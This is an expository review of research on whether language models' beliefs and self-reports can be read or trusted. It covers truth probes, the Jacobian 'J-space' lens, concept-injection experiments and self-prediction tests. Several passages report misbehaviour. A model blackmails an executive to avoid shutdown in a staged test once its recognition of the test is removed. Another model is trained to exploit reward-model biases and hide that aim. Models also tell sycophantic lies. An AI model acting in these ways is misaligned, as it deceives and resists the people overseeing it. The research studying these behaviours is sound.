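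Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, the probabilities a model gives to the number of stars in the Milky Way being even and being odd should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues built a probe around this idea, but it also worked poorly on negated statements. Coherence alone is not enough, since the statements that are true in a Sherlock Holmes story also fit together.

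Uniformity requires that one method of reading beliefs work across subjects, from cities to numbers. The newest results are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes usually carried over between definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so networks seem to contain a general direction for truth alongside narrower ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes carried over much less well when judging a statement took even a few extra steps.

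The failure on sycophancy is a problem for anyone who wants to check self-reports, because a model's words would be expected to differ from its beliefs when it tells a flattering lie.

A model uses a representation only if that representation guides what the model does. A probe can't show this by itself, because a network may carry information it never uses. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that activations predicted whether a model would classify sentences as coherent. The paper doesn't call this a concept of impossibility, because that would require evidence that it generalised to new systems of rules and played a causal part in the model's judgements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may instead measure how likely or coherent a sentence is.

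So models carry information about truth that researchers can read in many settings, but no probe has clearly met all four conditions at once.

### Beliefs, goals and suppositions

Even a perfect truth probe would leave out much of what people want to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes.

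Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is "thought logging", building systems that record an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. A truth probe does much less, because researchers have to supply the sentence and the probe detects at most one attitude to it. A log for an agent with a budget might contain the belief that a gamble has a 50% chance of paying off and the desire to take it.

Chalmers notes that attitudes, like other internal states, can be passing or lasting. A log of activations alone could therefore fail to show an agent's preference for gambles until the agent faced one.

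### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to list the concepts a model is ready to talk about, even if it never mentions them. The paper is from Anthropic and mostly concerns its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose researchers slightly change the activations partway through the network while the model reads a word. This changes the activations in the final layer, both at that word and at later ones, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute the average effect:

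J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations that layer ℓ passes on at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the corresponding list in the last layer at position t′, which is either the same as t or later. E is the average over positions and over a thousand sample texts. The result, called a Jacobian, is a grid of numbers, each giving the average effect of one activation in layer ℓ on one final activation. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises a final one by 0.03 in one text and 0.01 in another, the ratios are 3 and 1, and the average is 2.

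The averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. A pattern that leads to the word across many unrelated texts is more like a general readiness to say it.

To read a particular set of activations, the researchers compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the grid that the model itself uses to turn final activations into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting them gives a list of words.

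The method also gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own pattern of activations, v. The "J-space" is the set of activations that a few of these patterns can make up:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_kv_k, with no a below zero and k usually at most 25.

The J-space shares its units with everything else the network carries, so it is not a separate part of the network, despite its name. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Its contents are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they become the word the model is about to produce.

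The lens also works to some extent on small open models. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applied it to a 34-layer Google Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" topped the lens's list from layer 22 to layer 24. An older method, which treats each layer's activations as if they came from the final layer, showed "spider" only after layer 26.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

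Rhyming verse is a good place to look for intentions, because a poet often needs to choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes this way, and that intervening on the planned word changed the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same behaviour with the lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model had written any of the next line, the lens listed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then exchanged the amounts of the "fight" and "light" patterns in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the line ended "morning light".

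The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model had chosen "coming" partly because of a word it had not yet written. This is much of what people mean by an intention, which represents a future action and shapes the steps towards it. This one lasts only a few words, though, and isn't evidence that the model has long-term aims.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the researchers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked with two colleagues to try to repeat parts of the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced several results at least partly, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thought the cause could be mistakes in the replication or the weaker model.

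### Five tests of a workspace

According to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, specialised processes in the brain do most of their work unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties of such a workspace. They took no position on whether the model feels anything.

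| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport, and researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Control on request | The model thinks about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | The lens lists "orange", and the copy contains no fruit |
| Internal reasoning | The model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and researchers swap "spider" for "ant" | Its answer changes from 8 to 6 |
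| Flexible use | Researchers swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | It answers Beijing, Chinese and Asia |
| Selectivity | Researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | It names the language as French but continues the passage in Spanish |

The swaps often failed. On fifty questions like the one about the spider, they produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the tests of flexible use, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had hardly registered in the lens before the swap.

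The result for reports is partly built into the method, since the lens picks out patterns by their effect on words, so the evidence from reasoning is more surprising. Gurnee and colleagues found the full pattern for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also held the relevant J-space contents fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer as expected in 6% of trials. So the model seems to reason with the patterns it can put into words.

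Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests how one pattern can be used for many tasks. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

Sonnet 4.5 has imperfect control over its J-space. When researchers told it not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, "bridge" appeared in the lens anyway. Across forty such concepts, "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the same network before post-training. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself might have produced "damn", so the word isn't clear evidence that the model noticed its lapse.

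### What the model loses without it

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest word patterns at every position across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for the words the model was most likely to say next, so that any damage would come from lost reasoning rather than lost vocabulary.

With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text could then hold the intermediate steps.

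Under lighter suppression of the J-space, models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions of their own experience became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when they described someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about anyone's experience, so the change does not show that models' usual descriptions of their own experience report something in the J-space.

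### Thoughts that stay out of the answer

The J-space can also contain assessments that the model leaves out of its answer. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, Sonnet 4.5 preferred. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the other outcome. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the outcome it had not preferred, so someone who read only the answer would get its preference backwards.

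Another experiment used a staged scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything, and the model never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. They concluded that recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well. Nanda objected that removing such patterns also makes the model less likely to write words like "test", which could itself change what it does next. He still expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, though less so for confirming them.

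### Single words and missing structure

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximation. It can directly identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Some of the lists it produces make no sense to a human reader. The early layers might seem to lack meaningful content because of a fault in the lens. Nobody yet knows what makes a concept enter the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model could practise a harmful behaviour until it became automatic and no longer passed through the J-space.

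The lens's most serious limit for anyone looking for beliefs is that it lists concepts without structure. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. By Chalmers's standard, it finds concepts but neither propositions nor attitudes. When "leverage" appeared as the model read emails about the executive's affair, the model might have been planning to use the affair, or it might only have noticed that somebody could. The swaps help because they show what a concept does in a particular case, but each case needs a new experiment.

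### The invited commentaries

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They distinguish having information available throughout a system from self-monitoring, which includes detecting errors and knowing what one doesn't know. They saw clear evidence that information is available throughout Claude, but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. This matters for self-reports because a model could use a belief in its reasoning without registering that it holds it.

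Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by feeding the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still note large differences between the model and people, including that the model lacks a body, lasting memories of conversations, and the loops that sustain activity in the brain.

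Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, were convinced that some of Claude's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They were less sure that these form a single workspace. The lens selects patterns for their influence on words, and patterns selected this way could still work through separate mechanisms, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. If so, a model that reported accurately on its arithmetic might report badly on other things. The four researchers remained highly uncertain whether such models have subjective experience.

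Nanda was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory, but his replication shows how swapping one internal pattern for another can produce misleading evidence. If the patterns for "France" and "Paris" overlap, replacing "France" with "China" might change the answer directly, without any reasoning from country to capital. On Qwen's factual questions, swapping the answer itself worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which fits this simpler explanation. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against it.

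### If most processing can't be put into words

If the J-space is roughly what Gurnee and colleagues think it is, a model's self-reports can draw directly on only a small part of what drives its behaviour. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model's answer about the language followed the J-space, but its writing did not. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave sensible reasons that had little to do with their choices. A model that has to explain an automatic process may have to rely on what people usually say about such processes.

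Asking a question can also change what there is to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length. The model continued the passage and broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model correctly answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed its answer to 65, but the same change had no effect on where it broke lines when it was just writing. The model's correct answer therefore doesn't show that it had the number in a reportable form before the question.

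An agent's taste for gambles might work the same way. If training has made gambling automatic, "I have no particular liking for risk" could be wrong even if it is the best answer that the part of the model producing reports can give. A denial is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if models could put most of their processing into words.

Lasting dispositions sometimes reach the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores its answers, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The model with the hidden aim had the relevant concepts in a form it could have put into words, but it had been trained to hide that aim.

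## Whether reports respond to changes made inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model's statements about itself depend on concepts in its activations by changing the activations while keeping the input text the same. Finding those concepts in the activations does not show that the statements depend on them.

### How concept injection works

Researchers call this method concept injection. Lindsey used it on nine Claude models. For the word "bread", it works like this:

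1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", and record the activations in one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and average the results.
3. Subtract the average from the recording for bread. What remains is roughly the pattern for bread.
4. Start a new conversation that doesn't mention bread, and add the pattern to the same layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.

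In symbols, the activations h become

h′ = h + α(h_bread − h_average)

where α is the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three activations. If they are (5, 1, 2) for bread and (3, 1, 4) on average, the pattern is (2, 0, −2). If they are (1, 4, 3) during the new conversation, an injection at strength 2 changes them to (5, 4, −1). When the strength is too low the model shows no sign of the injection, and when it is too high the answers become incoherent.

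### Detecting and naming the concept

Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the right concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

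A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model says "yes" on 20% of those and never on the others. A "yes" then means there was certainly an injection, but after a "no" there is still a 44% chance of one (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

A correct report can still include made-up details. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 connected it with loudness or shouting, which seems right. It also called the thought "overly intense", but the experiment provided no way to check that description.

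Lindsey tested some simpler explanations, including that the model claims to detect a thought just because this is an easy way to start talking about the injected concept. When the prompt also invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections. Random patterns were much harder for the model to detect than concepts. They had to be about as large as a concept injected at strength 8, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100.

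The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey only asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested the model had recognised an injected thought.

### Telling thoughts from text, and recalling an intention

A model might mistake an injected pattern for something it has read. Lindsey therefore showed models a sentence while injecting the pattern for an unrelated word, and asked them either to repeat the sentence or to name the word they were thinking about. All the models did well above chance at distinguishing the sentence from the injected word. Lindsey did not find this very surprising, since a network's middle layers are already known to hold more abstract information than the words themselves. Performance fell substantially when the prompt left out the instruction to answer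 immediately.

In the experiment on intentions, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey went back and injected the pattern for bread before the word appeared, the model often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it.

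The new answer was false, because the model had not chosen the word with or without the injection. If the model had only reread the conversation and judged whether "bread" was a likely reply, the injection should have made no difference. The model seems instead to have compared the word with a record of what it had been about to say. The same injection made after the word appeared did not have a similar effect.

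This experiment worked best in a layer just over halfway through the network, while the detection experiment worked best in a different layer. Lindsey concluded that models probably have several narrow introspective abilities rather than one general one. A model that can recall what it was about to say may therefore be unable to report its other states.

### Whether injection just makes a model say "yes"

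Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a large change, because a model that is very confident of "no" can become much less confident and still answer "no" nearly every time.

A better measure is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative values mean that "no" is more likely. Imagine that an injection has these effects:

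| Question | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −8 | −3 | 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −1 | +1 | 27% | 73% |

The injection moved the first question by 5 units and the second, which was about thoughts, by only 2. But the chance of "yes" rose by less than 5 percentage points on the first and by 46 on the second, so someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that the injection had mainly affected the second.

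Lindsey's control has this weakness. If an injection raised "yes" from 1% to 20% on the detection question, the log-odds of "yes" would rise by 3.2. The same rise on a question that started at log-odds of −8 would produce a "yes" only 0.8% of the time, which a few dozen trials could easily miss.

By this measure, the evidence that small models can detect injections is weak. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared answers to the detection question with answers to a control question and found that each injection shifted both by almost exactly the same amount (r = 0.999). It notes that larger models may not have this problem.

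In a similar comparison of 14 open models from five families, injections shifted answers to the detection question no further, on average, than answers to factual questions. But the detection answers shifted about 4 units further than the factual ones in one small Qwen model, and almost 3 units less in a larger one. Injections also tended to make confident answers less confident, whether they were "yes" or "no", so the general effect was not simply a push towards "yes". When the question named a particular concept, no model shifted significantly further towards "yes" when that concept was the one injected.

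One reply is that this comparison didn't test whether the models could report an earlier state, because the injection stayed on while they answered and could have affected their answers directly. That is a good reason to use a different design, but it doesn't defend the original result, because Lindsey's detection experiment also left the injection on.

### Turning the injection off before asking

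In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They removed the injection before asking the model whether there had been one. A transformer saves some intermediate results from text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and the model could detect the injection only through these saved results.

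They measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". It depended heavily on what else was in the prompt:

| Background text in the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, with the summary of Lindsey's paper | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document argued that models can introspect, so it might have persuaded the model to claim that it could. But persuasion alone should have raised both columns. The model reported 39.9% of injections and was right on 99.2% of ordinary trials. These average to an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

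Other prompts worked even better. The model reached 84% when it was asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and the background text was meaningless filler. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the concept might directly affect a model's answer to this question without the model recognising that anything had happened to it. The document that helped this model lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%. These differences, which nobody has explained well, make it risky to draw conclusions about a model from a single prompt.

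A model can also contain information that contradicts its report. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read each of the Qwen model's later layers as though it were the last, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers.

The controls gave mixed results. Injections hardly changed the answers to obvious questions, but a large shift on such questions may not show up in percentages. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, "yes" rose by as much as 26 percentage points. Under some prompts, the answers to these questions changed more than the answer to the question about injection.

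The identification test is more convincing because a general push towards "yes" cannot improve the model's score. The model saw a numbered list of nine concepts, reordered between trials, and had to give the number of the injected one. When its answers were read from a late layer, it correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Under the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17, about as much as narrowing nine possibilities down to three.

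### From the injection to the answer

Two studies have traced how an injection leads to a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mostly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts with no false positives. They approximated parts of the network with simpler pieces, called features, and found that the process has two stages.

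Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features called "evidence carriers" respond weakly. Some react to particular topics, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others react to many kinds of change. Together they suppress a smaller group of "gate" features in later layers. The gates normally push the model to answer "no", so suppressing them allows it to answer "yes".

Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates directly. When they reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one, and the model then reported a thought up to 25% of the time, although none had been injected.

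They also found evidence that the injections do not simply push the model to say "yes". If one direction in the activations made the model say "yes", injecting the difference between two concepts, A − B, might trigger a report, but the opposite injection, B − A, should not. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, both injections triggered a report 23% of the time.

The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. OLMo, another model, has versions available from each stage of training. It first responded differently to the two cases after it learned to prefer some answers over others. Training it only to imitate good answers wasn't enough. The subject of the training answers didn't matter much, and nobody had trained the model to detect injections.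 Perhaps preference training gives a model a firm habit of saying "no", which an injection can then disturb.

Post-training also seems to suppress some of the model's ability to detect injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also used 400 concepts to train a single vector to add to the network, which raised detection on 100 new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false positives. Because this vector was the same on every trial, it contained no information about whether there was an injection, so the network must already have had that information.

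In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with one about location. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in a prompt, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first thing the model would write, so it could not use its own answer as evidence.

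| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The models did better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten words, so the injection affected which word they chose. A bias towards "yes" can't explain that. But unlike the larger models in the earlier studies, these models often reported an injection when there was none. With one set of labels, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection. Accuracy would also be lower for typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues used the 300 that had worked best in preliminary tests.

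They traced the reports to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Thirty-two "gate heads" mostly affected whether the model reported a change, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer mostly affected which word it named. They then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those recorded during an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those recorded during an injection at a second word. The models named the second word in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

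### Detecting something without knowing what

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models notice that something is unusual without knowing what it is. They injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. Qwen gave no false positives in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50. In the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time.

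The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, injecting "trumpets" might lead to guesses like "music".

The right guesses have a simple explanation too. Injecting a concept tends to make a model's writing drift towards it whatever the topic, so the model may name the concept without having identified it. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came later, after an average of up to 43 words. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model detected injections about as often, but for injections at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less.

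This weakens Lindsey's result, because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the right concept, and the naming may have been a side effect of the injection. It is harder to explain Pearson-Vogel's result this way, because the model chose the right number from a shuffled list after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this point.

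Lederman and Mahowald also asked deliberately silly questions. Under a strong injection in one of the layers where detection worked well, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so they concluded that the detection was real. But in many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

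### Strange text and strange activations

A model's "yes" might also mean only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an unusual internal state was also a trial with an injection. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations.

When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could report only an injection or nothing, they often called these trials injections. The mistake is understandable, since they had no way to report that the prompt was odd. But when Singh and colleagues added that option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported nothing. Gemma 3 27B, in which Lindsey's result had partly replicated, also failed.

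Pearson-Vogel's model had a similar limitation. It did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual state can itself be introspection, provided that the report depends on the state and doesn't go through the model's own text. They also put the concept words into the list of ten without injecting anything, and the models rarely picked them out, so in that task an unusual word didn't have the same effect as an unusual activation. But even if detecting anomalies counts as introspection, a model's "yes" is less useful if the model can't distinguish tampering from a strange prompt, because an operator would want to respond differently to the two.

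### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Other experiments seemed to show that models could read their own activations without injection. Ji-An and colleagues ran sentences about everyday actions through a model and used its activations to label each sentence 0 or 1. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, and they took this as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

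But the text may give the label away. Some labels came from a classifier trained to separate ethical violations from harmless actions, so a model could succeed by noticing that telling a baby you hated her is worse than telling her you loved her.

Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier. The new labels still depended on the activations, but no longer on anything obvious in the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label. On another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the network's initial representation of the words did at least as well as the models.

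They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models a fact and a contradictory claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The test measured how strongly a model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the true answer and 42% about the false one. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%.

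These results mean that neither test provides evidence of introspection, but they are only weak evidence that models can't introspect. Shuffled labels define an arbitrary direction in the activations, which the model may never use. A model that can't report this direction might still be able to report states it does use, just as a person might know they were hungry without being able to report the average activity of a random set of neurons.

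### Ratings that change what they measure

People also ask models to rate their own states with numbers, for example in assessments of the models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was. They checked the probes by pushing the activations in each direction, and another model could usually identify the direction from the answers.

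After each reply in 100 conversations, the researchers asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. They read the probe before and after the question. Asking the question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, so the model was in a very different state by the time it answered. A question about the length of its last reply had just as large an effect, so the change came from being asked something rather than from attention to feelings.

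The ratings matched the model's state after the question better than its state before it. Even in the cases with a clear link, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, while the reading after it explained 14%. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a model was doing during the conversation. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' readings fell.

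Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings did depend on something inside the models. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, and a model's ratings of its own state were closely related to its ratings of the user's. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to the particular states they were meant to report.

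The probes may also be imperfect, because a probe used after the question could partly pick up the number the model is about to give. That would exaggerate the link between the ratings and the later state and make the ratings look better than they are, so it doesn't weaken the main objection. Larger models' ratings were no more specific and no closer to the state before the question, though all the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

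### Which claims survive

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other explanations could account for much of what looked like introspection. The most promising models can be tested in this way only by their developers, so Shiller thinks the developers now have to show that those models are different.

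The stronger claims need more evidence. Nobody has shown that a model recognises an injection as a change to its own activations, and the open models tested for this failed. The claim that models can identify the content of an injected thought is also in doubt, though the test with nine concepts gives it some support. None of these experiments justifies relying on a model's ordinary statements about its states. Even Opus 4.1 missed most injections, and other models' answers changed with small differences in the prompt.

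The evidence still supports the more modest claim that, in several models, changing only the activations can change a report while the text stays fixed. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain how models identified the right word out of ten, and resetting the gate features in Gemma cut its reports by about three-quarters. A model's self-reports can therefore depend on its temporary internal states and are not always imitation.

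Developers could test the stronger claims by combining features of these experiments. They would turn the injection off before asking, make the model choose among several places or concepts, and score the first word of its answer. They would also include prompts that introduce the same concept through text alone. A model that passed could identify what had changed and whether the change came from its input. Neither a bias towards "yes" nor a general ability to detect that something was unusual would explain that result.

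## Whether models know their own behaviour and reasons better than an observer does

A bank that wants to know how its agent would handle an unusual investment could ask the agent or a second model that had studied the agent's past decisions. The sampling-temperature test could not show which is the better source, because neither the models nor the observers beat chance. Other experiments use tasks on which the models, the observers or both succeed.

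### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask it for the second letter of the answer it would give to that prompt. The correct reply would be "u", and the model had to give it without writing out any reasoning first.

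The main experiment compared two models:

1. Train model A on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own answers.
2. Train a different model, B, on the same number and mix of questions about A's answers.
3. Ask both of them to predict A's answers to types of prompt that were not in the training.

If A had only the training examples to go on, it should have no consistent advantage over B. But it did have one:

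| Model A | A's accuracy about itself | B's accuracy about A |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, so a lack of ability can't explain why it predicted Llama so badly. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35% even with more examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point when predicting itself.

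In another test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered other prompts. Without further training on questions about itself, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones only 21.7%, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

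The ability was narrow. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they did no better than this on questions about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

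### Why the other model might do worse

Binder and colleagues suggest that A simulates itself. Its earlier layers might produce "Fuji", just as they would if it had received the prompt directly, and its later layers might then pick out the second letter. B might go through the same steps but produce "Everest" and reply "v". To predict A's answer better, B would have to learn which mountain A tends to name, and examples about animals and number sequences would not teach it that.

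On this explanation, A does well because it has the habits it is predicting, and it doesn't need to observe them. Binder and colleagues would still call this introspection, which they define as correctly reporting a fact that a stronger model could not report even if it had A's training data. But B had only examples of A's behaviour, which they assumed were roughly as good as all of A's training data. A model trained on all the same data as A might well have said "Fuji" too.

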